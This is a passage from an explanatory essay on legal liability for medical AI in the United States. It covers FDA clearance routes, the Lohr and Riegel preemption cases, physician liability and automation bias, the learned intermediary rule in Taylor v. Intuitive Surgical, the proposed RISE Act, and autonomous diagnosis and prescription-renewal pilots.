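| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA warns that its list is not comprehensive, but the proportions have been stable. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* also found that 96% of the 1,247 devices then on the list had come through 510(k).

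The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one only through premarket approval, but even specialists blur the two. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) uses "approved" in its title, although the FDA had cleared 877 of the 903 devices it studied through 510(k) and given premarket approval to two. Jurors who hear that a tool was "FDA-approved" may well think it went through the 1,200-hour review for premarket approval.

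### How much testing a clearance involves

Windecker and colleagues looked for clinical evidence in the documents that the FDA publishes about each device. They found a reported study of clinical performance for 505 of the 903 devices (55.9%). They found a statement that nobody had done such a study for 218 (24.1%), and no information either way for the remaining 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were reported as randomised trials. Many of the others tested the software on old scans, and about half had no reported design.

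In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the trials partly through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they probably missed some. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard for a tool that only marks suspicious areas on a scan, because they depend on what happens after the scan. For such a tool, it would be reasonable to accept good evidence that it marks the right areas.

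But that evidence is often thin too. Windecker and colleagues found a published figure for sensitivity, the share of real cases that a device catches, for only 183 of the 505 devices with a clinical study. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found that fewer than half of the FDA's summaries gave a sample size. The median among those that did was 300. Suppose a tool was tested on 300 scans, 30 of which showed the disease, and it caught all 30. Its true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten, because a tool that misses one case in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

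It is less clear whether weak testing leads to more faulty devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Whether a device included hardware mattered more than whether it had a clinical study. The problem most often reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a 510(k) comparison of two products may easily miss.

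### Lohr and Riegel

Two Supreme Court cases against Medtronic determine when a patient can sue the maker of a medical device. Both interpret the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

*Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) arose after Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the cause was probably a defect in the lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982, less than two months after Medtronic notified the agency, and had emphasised that clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Lohr sued for negligence and strict liability. Medtronic argued that federal law displaced her claims, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The FDA had found only that the lead was equivalent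 to older ones and had not required any particular design, so a claim that the design was unsafe did not conflict with any federal requirement. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling did not block her other claims either, because those rules applied to almost every device.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. The Court held that the catheter's premarket approval blocked his claims about its design and label. The FDA had examined this particular device, and Medtronic had to make it with almost no deviation from the approved specifications. A jury verdict that it should have been safer would have imposed a different requirement. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, the same worry about hindsight as with the $20 check.

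Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own rules, because compensating them under state law adds nothing to what federal law requires. For example, a patient might show that the maker shipped software that differed from the approved version. But as Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent, this doesn't help someone injured by a device made exactly as approved that turned out to be unsafe. The FDA can order a recall or a refund, but the 1976 law created no federal compensation for injured patients. Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress, acting after a contraceptive device had injured many women, had meant to take away patients' right to sue. Justice Stevens largely agreed with her history, but thought the wording of the statute required him to side with the majority.

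The distinction between the two cases is sensible because it follows Geistfeld's principle that a court should defer to what a regulator actually decided, and in *Lohr* the FDA had decided very little about safety. But it also leaves patients injured by the most thoroughly reviewed devices with the weakest claims.

*Lohr* matters far more for AI than *Riegel* does, because it leaves the makers of 1,553 listed devices open to design claims, while *Riegel* protects the makers of 21, on the September 2026 figures. Neither case dealt with De Novo devices, of which the list has 40. Their makers could argue that the FDA has judged the devices' safety and set controls for that type of device, and patients could reply that such controls rarely require a particular design.

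The FDA now lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to an AI model and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. In *Riegel*, however, the Court relied on the fact that the approved device stayed almost the same. If a model with premarket approval is retrained under such a plan and then misses a tumour, the patient could argue that the FDA never examined the version that read her scan. The maker could answer that the FDA examined and approved the method for producing that version.

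Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that lawsuits should keep a substantial role while the FDA adapts to software that changes. She wants the agency to shift some emphasis from approval before sale to monitoring afterwards, and she thinks lawsuits can reveal information about harm that regulators don't yet have. That is a good reason to be glad that most AI devices fall under *Lohr*, at least until the FDA has better information about how they perform in use.

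Neither ruling protects doctors, because the preemption clause concerns requirements for devices and a malpractice claim is about how a doctor practised. In *Riegel*, the doctor used the catheter in a heavily calcified artery, against the label's warning, and inflated it to 10 atmospheres when the limit was eight. If a patient can't sue the maker, the doctor and the hospital may be the only defendants left.

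### Who is liable for a missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a cleared AI tool that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. A radiologist reads each X-ray with the tool's result on the screen. One patient has an early lung tumour, and there are four possibilities.

| | Radiologist follows the AI | Radiologist overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right and marks the tumour** | The patient gets prompt treatment and has no claim | The tumour is missed, and the patient's best claim is against the radiologist |
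| **AI is wrong and marks nothing** | The tumour is missed, and the patient may have claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the maker | The radiologist finds the tumour, and the patient has no claim |

If the AI marks nothing and the radiologist agrees, missing a tumour, her lawyer will bring up the clearance. It is some evidence that the hospital was reasonable to buy the tool and that she was reasonable to use it, but not that she looked at the X-ray properly. If most competent radiologists would have seen the tumour, she was probably negligent, whatever the AI found. If it was so faint that most would have missed it, she probably wasn't, with or without the AI. The clearance could even hurt her defence if the label says the tool is meant to supplement a radiologist's own reading and she relied on it instead.

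The lack of an AI flag could also help her if the jurors learn, as in the brain bleed experiment, that the tool rarely misses anything. But many cleared devices have no published miss rate for her lawyer to cite.

When the AI marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the clearance helps the patient's case. Her lawyer can show the jury the marked image and ask why the radiologist ignored a tool that the FDA had reviewed. Overriding the tool isn't negligent in itself. If it marks 20 harmless shadows for every tumour, a good radiologist will dismiss most of its marks, so negligence depends on whether the radiologist had a sensible reason to dismiss this one. The maker is unlikely to be held liable because its product found the tumour.

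FDA clearance counts somewhat in favour of a radiologist who agreed with the AI and somewhat against one who didn't. False alarms are an exception, because the harm then comes from following the AI. For example, the AI might mark a harmless scar, leading the radiologist to order a biopsy that punctures the patient's lung.

The patient also has to prove that the delay hurt her. Say she had a 40% chance of survival when the X-ray was taken and a 25% chance by the time another doctor found the tumour. Under the traditional rule, her family must show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have saved her, which they cannot do because her chance was already below 50%. Many American states allow compensation for the lost chance itself, here 15 percentage points.

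Patients can sue the maker under *Lohr*, but one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because a tool that catches 95% of tumours misses 5% even when it works as designed. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, warn that gaps in liability are likely when, among other conditions, nobody can explain an AI's harmful output, the system functioned as designed, and its maker complied with the safety regulations. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, a largely European analysis, expect patients with a difficult case against a maker to sue the doctor or hospital instead, even if the AI was the real cause.

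The hospital can be liable for the negligence of radiologists it employs, and also for how it chooses and maintains the tool. FDA clearance is a weaker excuse for the hospital than it looks, because the hospital can run the software on its own old scans and count the errors, which neither the FDA nor a single radiologist can easily do. A tool's wide use is no substitute for this test. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that more than half of US hospitals had deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet it failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

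### If following the AI becomes the standard of care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), is the best-known analysis of doctors' liability for using AI. It sets out eight scenarios, which vary in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. On their reading of current law, a doctor risks liability only by departing from standard care and harming the patient. A doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice from an AI and gives the usual treatment is therefore not liable, even if the patient dies. They conclude that the safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do, which wastes much of its value.

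This works better for treatment than for reading images. A doctor can look up the standard dose of a drug in a textbook or guideline, but not whether a patient's X-ray shows a tumour. The standard for reading images is the skill of a competent radiologist, and an AI that finds more tumours than she does may change what people expect of her.

Price, Gerke and Cohen recognised that the standard of care could shift in this way. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that it would. They argued that once machines clearly diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will require doctors to use them, and eventually there will be strong pressure to leave diagnosis to the machines. They worried that doctors would then be unable to check the machines' work, and suggested that the law might have to require meaningful human involvement.

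Doctors could fairly soon have a duty to use an AI tool where good evidence shows that it detects disease they miss. A duty to follow the tool's advice is harder to justify while doctors still catch some of its mistakes. FDA clearance alone shouldn't create either duty. A finding that a new tool is equivalent to an older one does not show that a radiologist who works without the new one is careless.

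Doctors may start following the AI long before any court tells them to. Wei and colleagues show why with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right and *L* the cost to the doctor of full liability. A doctor who overrides a correct AI bears all of *L*. One who follows a wrong AI bears only a share *s* of it, because she can blame the maker or argue that the machine's agreement shows she was careful. Following the AI then costs her (1 − *p*)*sL* on average, and overriding it costs her *pL*. The two are equal when

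*p* = *s* / (1 + *s*).

If she would bear half of the liability for a shared mistake, the threshold is one-third. Suppose she has studied the X-ray and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the AI is right. Her expected liability is 0.6 × 0.5*L* = 0.3*L* if she follows the AI and 0.4*L* if she overrides it. She therefore reduces her expected liability by following the AI, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

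The model exaggerates the danger because it assumes the radiologist is fully liable whenever she overrides a correct AI, whereas a court would ask whether she had good reason to. It also leaves out her concern for the patient. But it is useful for judging proposals to shield doctors. A law that protected doctors only when they followed a cleared tool would reduce *s* to zero, and therefore the threshold too. If she considered only liability, the radiologist should then agree with the AI however unlikely she thinks it is to be right.

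Wei and colleagues propose AI that explains its conclusions, so that doctors can judge them as they would a colleague's. The trial of CORA, the system that cites its sources, gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because physicians often missed its wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. An explanation helps a doctor catch mistakes only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong.

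### Software that the FDA does not review

Some medical AI needs no FDA review, because Congress decided that the doctor can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software must meet all of them to be excluded.

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
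2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The tumour-marking tool fails the first condition no matter how well its results are explained, but software that drafts a report from the radiologist's written findings can qualify.

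The FDA reads the third condition to exclude software that gives a specific directive instead of options. But under the 2026 guidance, it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the new guidance as a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without review. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental and notes that the statutory framework is the same. Both descriptions are accurate, but the change could determine whether a company whose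 software gives one answer needs FDA review.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how well it performed in testing. The output should also flag missing or unusual patient information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the FDA accepts that automation bias gets worse when doctors have no time to consider other evidence. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from review, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is not.

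This accounts for automation bias only where time is short. The doctors in the experiments often followed wrong advice on written cases, with no emergency. The statutory test also concerns the software's intended use, and doctors may not check each recommendation even if the maker intends them to. A description of the training data may help a doctor decide whether to trust the program in general, but it won't necessarily show her that a particular recommendation is wrong.

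The exemption leaves more of the responsibility with the doctor. The maker of exempt software cannot rely on *Riegel*, since the preemption clause covers only devices, and the doctor cannot cite a clearance. Suppose the doctor follows the program's recommendation and prescribes an antibiotic without checking the patient's chart, which records a severe allergy to that drug. The patient's lawyer can point out that the company could sell the program without FDA review only because doctors were supposed to check its recommendations themselves.

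## The learned intermediary rule, a surgical robot and the RISE Act

The idea that a company may count on a doctor to check its product is much older than clinical software. Makers of dangerous products normally have to warn the people their products might injure. Most American states relax this duty for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor does not have to warn the patient as well.

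The Washington Supreme Court gave the usual reasons for the learned intermediary rule in a 1978 case about a contraceptive device that could perforate the uterus. A patient can get such a product only through a doctor, who has a duty to learn about it and judge whether it suits that patient. The patient relies mainly on the doctor's judgement, and the doctor chooses which facts to pass on. A maker that has properly warned the doctor may therefore assume that the doctor will use the warning in the patient's interest. Owens (2017) later quoted the 1978 opinion at length in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*

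Suppose a drug is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. The manufacturer can't tell whose kidneys are weak, but a doctor can order a blood test. If the label carries the warning and the doctor skips the test, the patient has a good claim against the doctor and almost none against the manufacturer for failing to warn. A clear warning therefore protects the manufacturer but leaves the doctor, as the drug's user, worse off, because she can't argue that nobody told her about the danger.

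Sometimes the manufacturer avoids liability even when its warning was poor. Boranian (2022) explains, on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, that the patient usually has to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. In 2024, California's Supreme Court loosened this requirement by letting a patient instead show that the doctor would have relayed the stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

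The main exceptions cover situations where the doctor plays little part in choosing the product. In mass vaccination campaigns, where no doctor considers each patient individually, courts have required manufacturers to make sure that warnings reach the patients. The highest court in Massachusetts made an exception for birth control pills in 1985, partly because women choose them for themselves and rarely see a doctor about them. New Jersey's highest court made another in 1999 for products that companies advertise directly to patients. Most states have adopted neither of these last two exceptions. Under the more general principle in section 6 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a manufacturer has to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

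### A surgeon's first unsupervised operation

In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate with the da Vinci System, a robot that surgeons control remotely to operate through small incisions. Harrison Medical Center, a hospital in Washington State, had bought the robot from its maker, Intuitive Surgical. The FDA had cleared it for prostate operations in 2001.

Bildsten had removed between 80 and 100 prostates by open surgery. He had done only two with the robot, both under supervision, and experts later testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with it. Intuitive's training programme required two supervised operations, and Harrison required no more than that before letting a surgeon operate alone. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four.

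Intuitive had given surgeons specific advice about which patients to choose and how to operate on them, and Bildsten departed from all of it.

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Choose simple cases for the first unsupervised operations | Bildsten's first unsupervised operation, on a patient he knew "was not an optimal candidate" |
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | Taylor's was 39 |
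| Avoid patients with previous lower abdominal surgery | Taylor had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | Bildsten did not, because of Taylor's weight |

During the operation, Taylor's rectal wall tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and a colleague repaired the tear, but Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He became incontinent, needed a colostomy bag and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

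The Taylors settled with Bildsten, his partner, their practice and the hospital, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. At trial Intuitive argued that it had done its duty by warning the surgeon, and its own expert told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to him.

The judge declined to tell the jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, so they never considered whether it should have. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict for that reason and ordered a new trial. Washington's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. The learned intermediary doctrine didn't help Intuitive, since it concerns warnings to patients, and surgeons have no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital. The hospital also had its own legal duty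 to decide who was competent to use the robot, which it could not do properly without knowing the risks. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs an aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so a new jury would decide whether they were adequate, not whether Intuitive had been careful. Intuitive still had a strong argument for the retrial, because the judge could let jurors consider whether Bildsten's negligence, after such specific warnings, cut off the company's liability.

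Justice Madsen agreed in dissent that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but thought only the hospital could sue over it. In her view, the Taylors were trying to recover for the hospital's decision to let Bildsten operate, a claim they had already settled. Defence lawyers objected to the duty itself. Yeary (2017) called the decision "bizarre" and the duty unprecedented. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) argued that the court had not explained how warning the hospital could realistically have helped Taylor, since the surgeon was the one using the robot.

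Warning the hospital could still have helped, even though Bildsten had the warnings and went ahead anyway. Repeating them to him would have achieved nothing, but a hospital that knew the risks could have made rules, such as requiring four supervised operations before a surgeon's first one alone and excluding severely obese patients from a surgeon's first ten. Harrison might not have made such rules, but whether it would have is a question of fact for a jury.

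### Organisations that decide who may use an AI system

Other states don't have to follow the decision, which rests on a Washington statute. But according to a commentary on JD Supra, it might apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries, and many AI companies sell to organisations whose staff use the product on someone else's behalf.

A law firm that buys an AI research tool is in much the same position as Harrison. It decides which lawyers may use the tool, for what work and after how much training. Suppose the tool often misses recent appeal rulings, and the developer discloses this only in a login notice that lawyers click past. The partners who set the rules may never hear about it. If the developer tells the firm directly, the partners can turn the tool off for appeals or require a second search.

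A warning also makes it harder for the organisation to blame its staff. The Washington State Hospital Association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. It may also have seen that a hospital that had been given the list of risks would struggle to explain why two supervised operations were enough to qualify a surgeon. The FDA's clearance would not have been much of an excuse either, because it covered the robot, not Harrison's rules about who could operate it.

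### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would go well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. It would give AI developers federal immunity from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. The immunity would extend beyond medicine to law, engineering, finance and other licensed professions. The bill defines learned professionals as people with specialised training and a licence who owe their clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement when using tools.

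To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product, and keep them up to date:

- The **model card** describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed, its intended uses and limitations, and the safeguards against errors. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers.
- The **model specification** contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. They include the system prompt (text that the model receives before the user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, but must justify each redaction in writing.

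The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

The bill doesn't require certification, unlike California's proposal to shield certified AI. If a client sued, a court would have to decide whether the model card was good enough. Under the bill, the court would compare it with other developers' cards, so a card that disclosed little might pass if the others also disclosed little.

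The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way in which the product fails. Under the Act's text, a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update also causes harm after the deadline, although VentureBeat (2025) reported that missing the deadline is enough. If a developer learns on 1 March that its product overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and on 20 March a doctor relies on the product and a patient dies, the developer is probably still immune, unless its silence was reckless. If it still hasn't disclosed the flaw by 10 April and another patient dies, the family can overcome the immunity by showing that an update would have prevented the death.

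The immunity covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill leaves alone state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The learned intermediary doctrine is a defence only to the claim that a maker failed to warn, so Lora Lohr could sue over the design of her pacemaker lead whatever her doctor knew about it. The RISE Act, by contrast, would stop a patient from suing over an AI product that its developer had designed carelessly but documented well. It would also block claims by people who aren't the professional's clients. If an engineer uses AI to design a footbridge and the bridge collapses, the people on it could not sue the developer, even though they never hired the engineer.

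Senator Cynthia Lummis's office (2025) said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that professionals would keep the legal duty to exercise due diligence, verify the system's output and stand behind their advice. The RISE Act mentions professional obligations only in its findings and definitions, which don't impose that duty, so it would rest on existing malpractice law. The bill would not protect doctors or lawyers, and a careless professional would have no developer to share the damages with. Clients might recover nothing if the professional had been careful.

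A patient could argue that a doctor who accepted every recommendation without reading it was not exercising the "independent professional judgment" required by the definition, so the developer's immunity never applied. The developer would answer that the phrase describes a profession, not how one doctor acted in a particular case. If courts sided with the patient, developers would have a financial reason to design products that make doctors think about recommendations before accepting them.

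The bill also omits the separate warning to hospitals that the Washington court required in *Taylor*. It requires developers to send their documentation to learned professionals, whom it defines as individuals. A hospital could still read the public model card. The bill would displace a state claim like the Taylors'.

Congress has shown little interest in the bill and had not voted on it by its proposed start date, 1 December 2025. In April 2026 the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker listed no cosponsors, and in July PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still placed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, with no recorded activity. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Newer proposals would mostly expand liability instead. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles third parties face when suing AI developers,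 according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse.

### Can a model card work as a warning?

The best argument for the RISE Act is that professionals can't guard against weaknesses the developer keeps secret. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed it because it would push companies towards openness. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's policy lead, also had reservations that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, that companies might redact too much, and that a company could accept liability and publish nothing.

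A lawyer can benefit from a model card without understanding neural networks, just as a doctor can heed a drug's kidney warning without knowing its chemistry. If a developer discloses that its model sometimes invents case citations, a lawyer can look up every citation before filing, which takes little effort and is well within her skills. The specification could be just as useful. A doctor who learns that the system prompt limits answers to 100 words will know that an answer may leave out some side effects. Hospitals, insurers and professional bodies can also read the documents and turn them into rules for people who will never read them.

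But a good warning lets the professional identify dangerous cases. Bildsten could compare Taylor's body mass index with Intuitive's limit before operating. For a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, much of what a developer can report is average test performance. Suppose a model card reports 98% accuracy on legal questions, and a lawyer asks the model 50 questions a week. If her questions are like the test questions, she should expect about one wrong answer a week. The card doesn't show which one, so she has to check all 50 to find it, and the model saves her much less time. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software is stricter on this point, because it requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for each recommendation.

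Doctors can't detect some AI errors even when they check. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, is concerned that an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor might have no way to verify what information it used (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

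In other cases a professional could check the software's output but nobody does. Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to an Alabama clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a programme from a company called HeartWise, whose software classed each test result as normal or abnormal. The report listed Sampson's ultrasound measurements as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. Less than three weeks later he died of a congenital heart condition. HeartWise maintained that the clinic's doctors applied their own medical judgement to its reports, but one of those doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

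According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023 rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, the developer, for several reasons. It revived a fraud claim because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its programme. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds. Bettelheim describes only part of this outcome, writing that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

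Under the Restatement, a drug warning to a professional is enough only if she can use it to reduce the risk, and the same principle seems right for model cards. A lawyer can use a warning about invented citations this way, but often cannot use one about a subtle error in one of 50 convincing answers. The developer is usually better placed to deal with such errors because it can study failures across all its customers and change the model. A narrower bill could protect developers from claims that they hid a weakness they had disclosed, while leaving claims of careless design to the courts.

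The AMA wants nearly the reverse of the RISE Act. In November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Developers would have to disclose limitations and performance data and carry adequate insurance, with no immunity in return. Hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be liable for its errors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the group's framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who covers whose legal losses.

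The problem with the AMA's proposal is its condition that the physician used the product as intended. A developer can easily add a line to any manual telling doctors to verify every recommendation, and a doctor who skipped one check would then not have met the condition.

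## Medical AI that acts without a doctor

The learned intermediary rule and the RISE Act both assume that a professional stands between the product and the patient. But some medical AI makes diagnoses or renews prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each decision before it takes effect. It is hard to justify blaming a doctor for a decision she never saw, and some developers of these systems have offered to accept liability themselves.

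### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many of them miss. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic screen for the condition. Staff photograph both retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No eye doctor looks at the photographs. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 through De Novo classification, its route for new kinds of device.

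The main evidence was a trial run by Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. A specialist centre in Wisconsin diagnosed the same patients from more detailed images. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients the centre could diagnose. Its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 87.2%, and its specificity, the share of the other patients it cleared, was 90.7%. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%.

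The company paid for the trial, but the evidence is still much better than what most cleared devices have, because the researchers tested the system on new patients in the kind of clinic that would use it. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have more than mild retinopathy, the system will find about 87 of them, miss about 13, and refer about 84 people who don't have it.

The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it requires the clinic to use a specified camera. The FDA advised against testing people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision or who have had certain eye treatments. It also advised against testing pregnant women, because retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy.

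### The developer's offer

In 2020, Abràmoff and two co-authors argued that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for harm from its output if the clinic uses it properly and within its label. His company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts this liability and carries malpractice insurance. A primary care doctor uses the company's eye test because she can't make the diagnosis herself, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for an error. When AI only assists and the professional makes the final decision, most legal experts still hold her responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

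The AMA took a similar position on autonomous systems in 2019, seven years before its broader proposal to protect physicians. It holds that developers must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance, and write that acceptance into their contracts with users. It argues that liability should fall on whoever best knows a system's risks and can best prevent the harm. This is the cheapest-cost-avoider argument again, and it is strong here because a primary care doctor cannot tell which 13 of her patients the software missed.

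The AMA is protecting its members, and Digital Diagnostics is selling a product that doctors might not buy if they were liable for its mistakes. These interests don't make the argument wrong. The shift of liability away from doctors depends largely on a company's promise, whereas Britain has chosen to make a similar shift for self-driving cars by statute.

A company that accepts liability is also not necessarily promising to pay every patient the system fails. Suppose one of the 13 missed patients loses her sight. She would normally still have to prove that the software was defective or the company was careless, and, as with the missed tumour, a single error proves neither. If the contract only requires the company to cover what the clinic owes, and the clinic was careful, the company may have nothing to pay. The doctor would be protected from liability, but the patient could get no compensation.

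### Permission to renew prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It also has permission to use AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, where the law normally allows only licensed professionals to do this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

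The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The document is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The pilot runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It could originally renew 192 drugs, including blood thinners, contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but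 not controlled substances or injections.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. A doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) reported instead that the first phase covered 250 renewals in each category of drug, which would be a much stricter test. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of only 1.3 renewals per drug on the list, and might never see some drugs.

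This permission gives Doctronic relief from licensing rules, but it is not a certification. The agreement expressly states that it is not an endorsement or approval. It lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also leaves injured patients free to sue.

There is no federal finding to rely on either. Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered whether the software needs FDA review as a medical device and whether it conflicts with a federal law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene,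 according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the first five months showed

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, none of them prescription renewals, in which its treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time.

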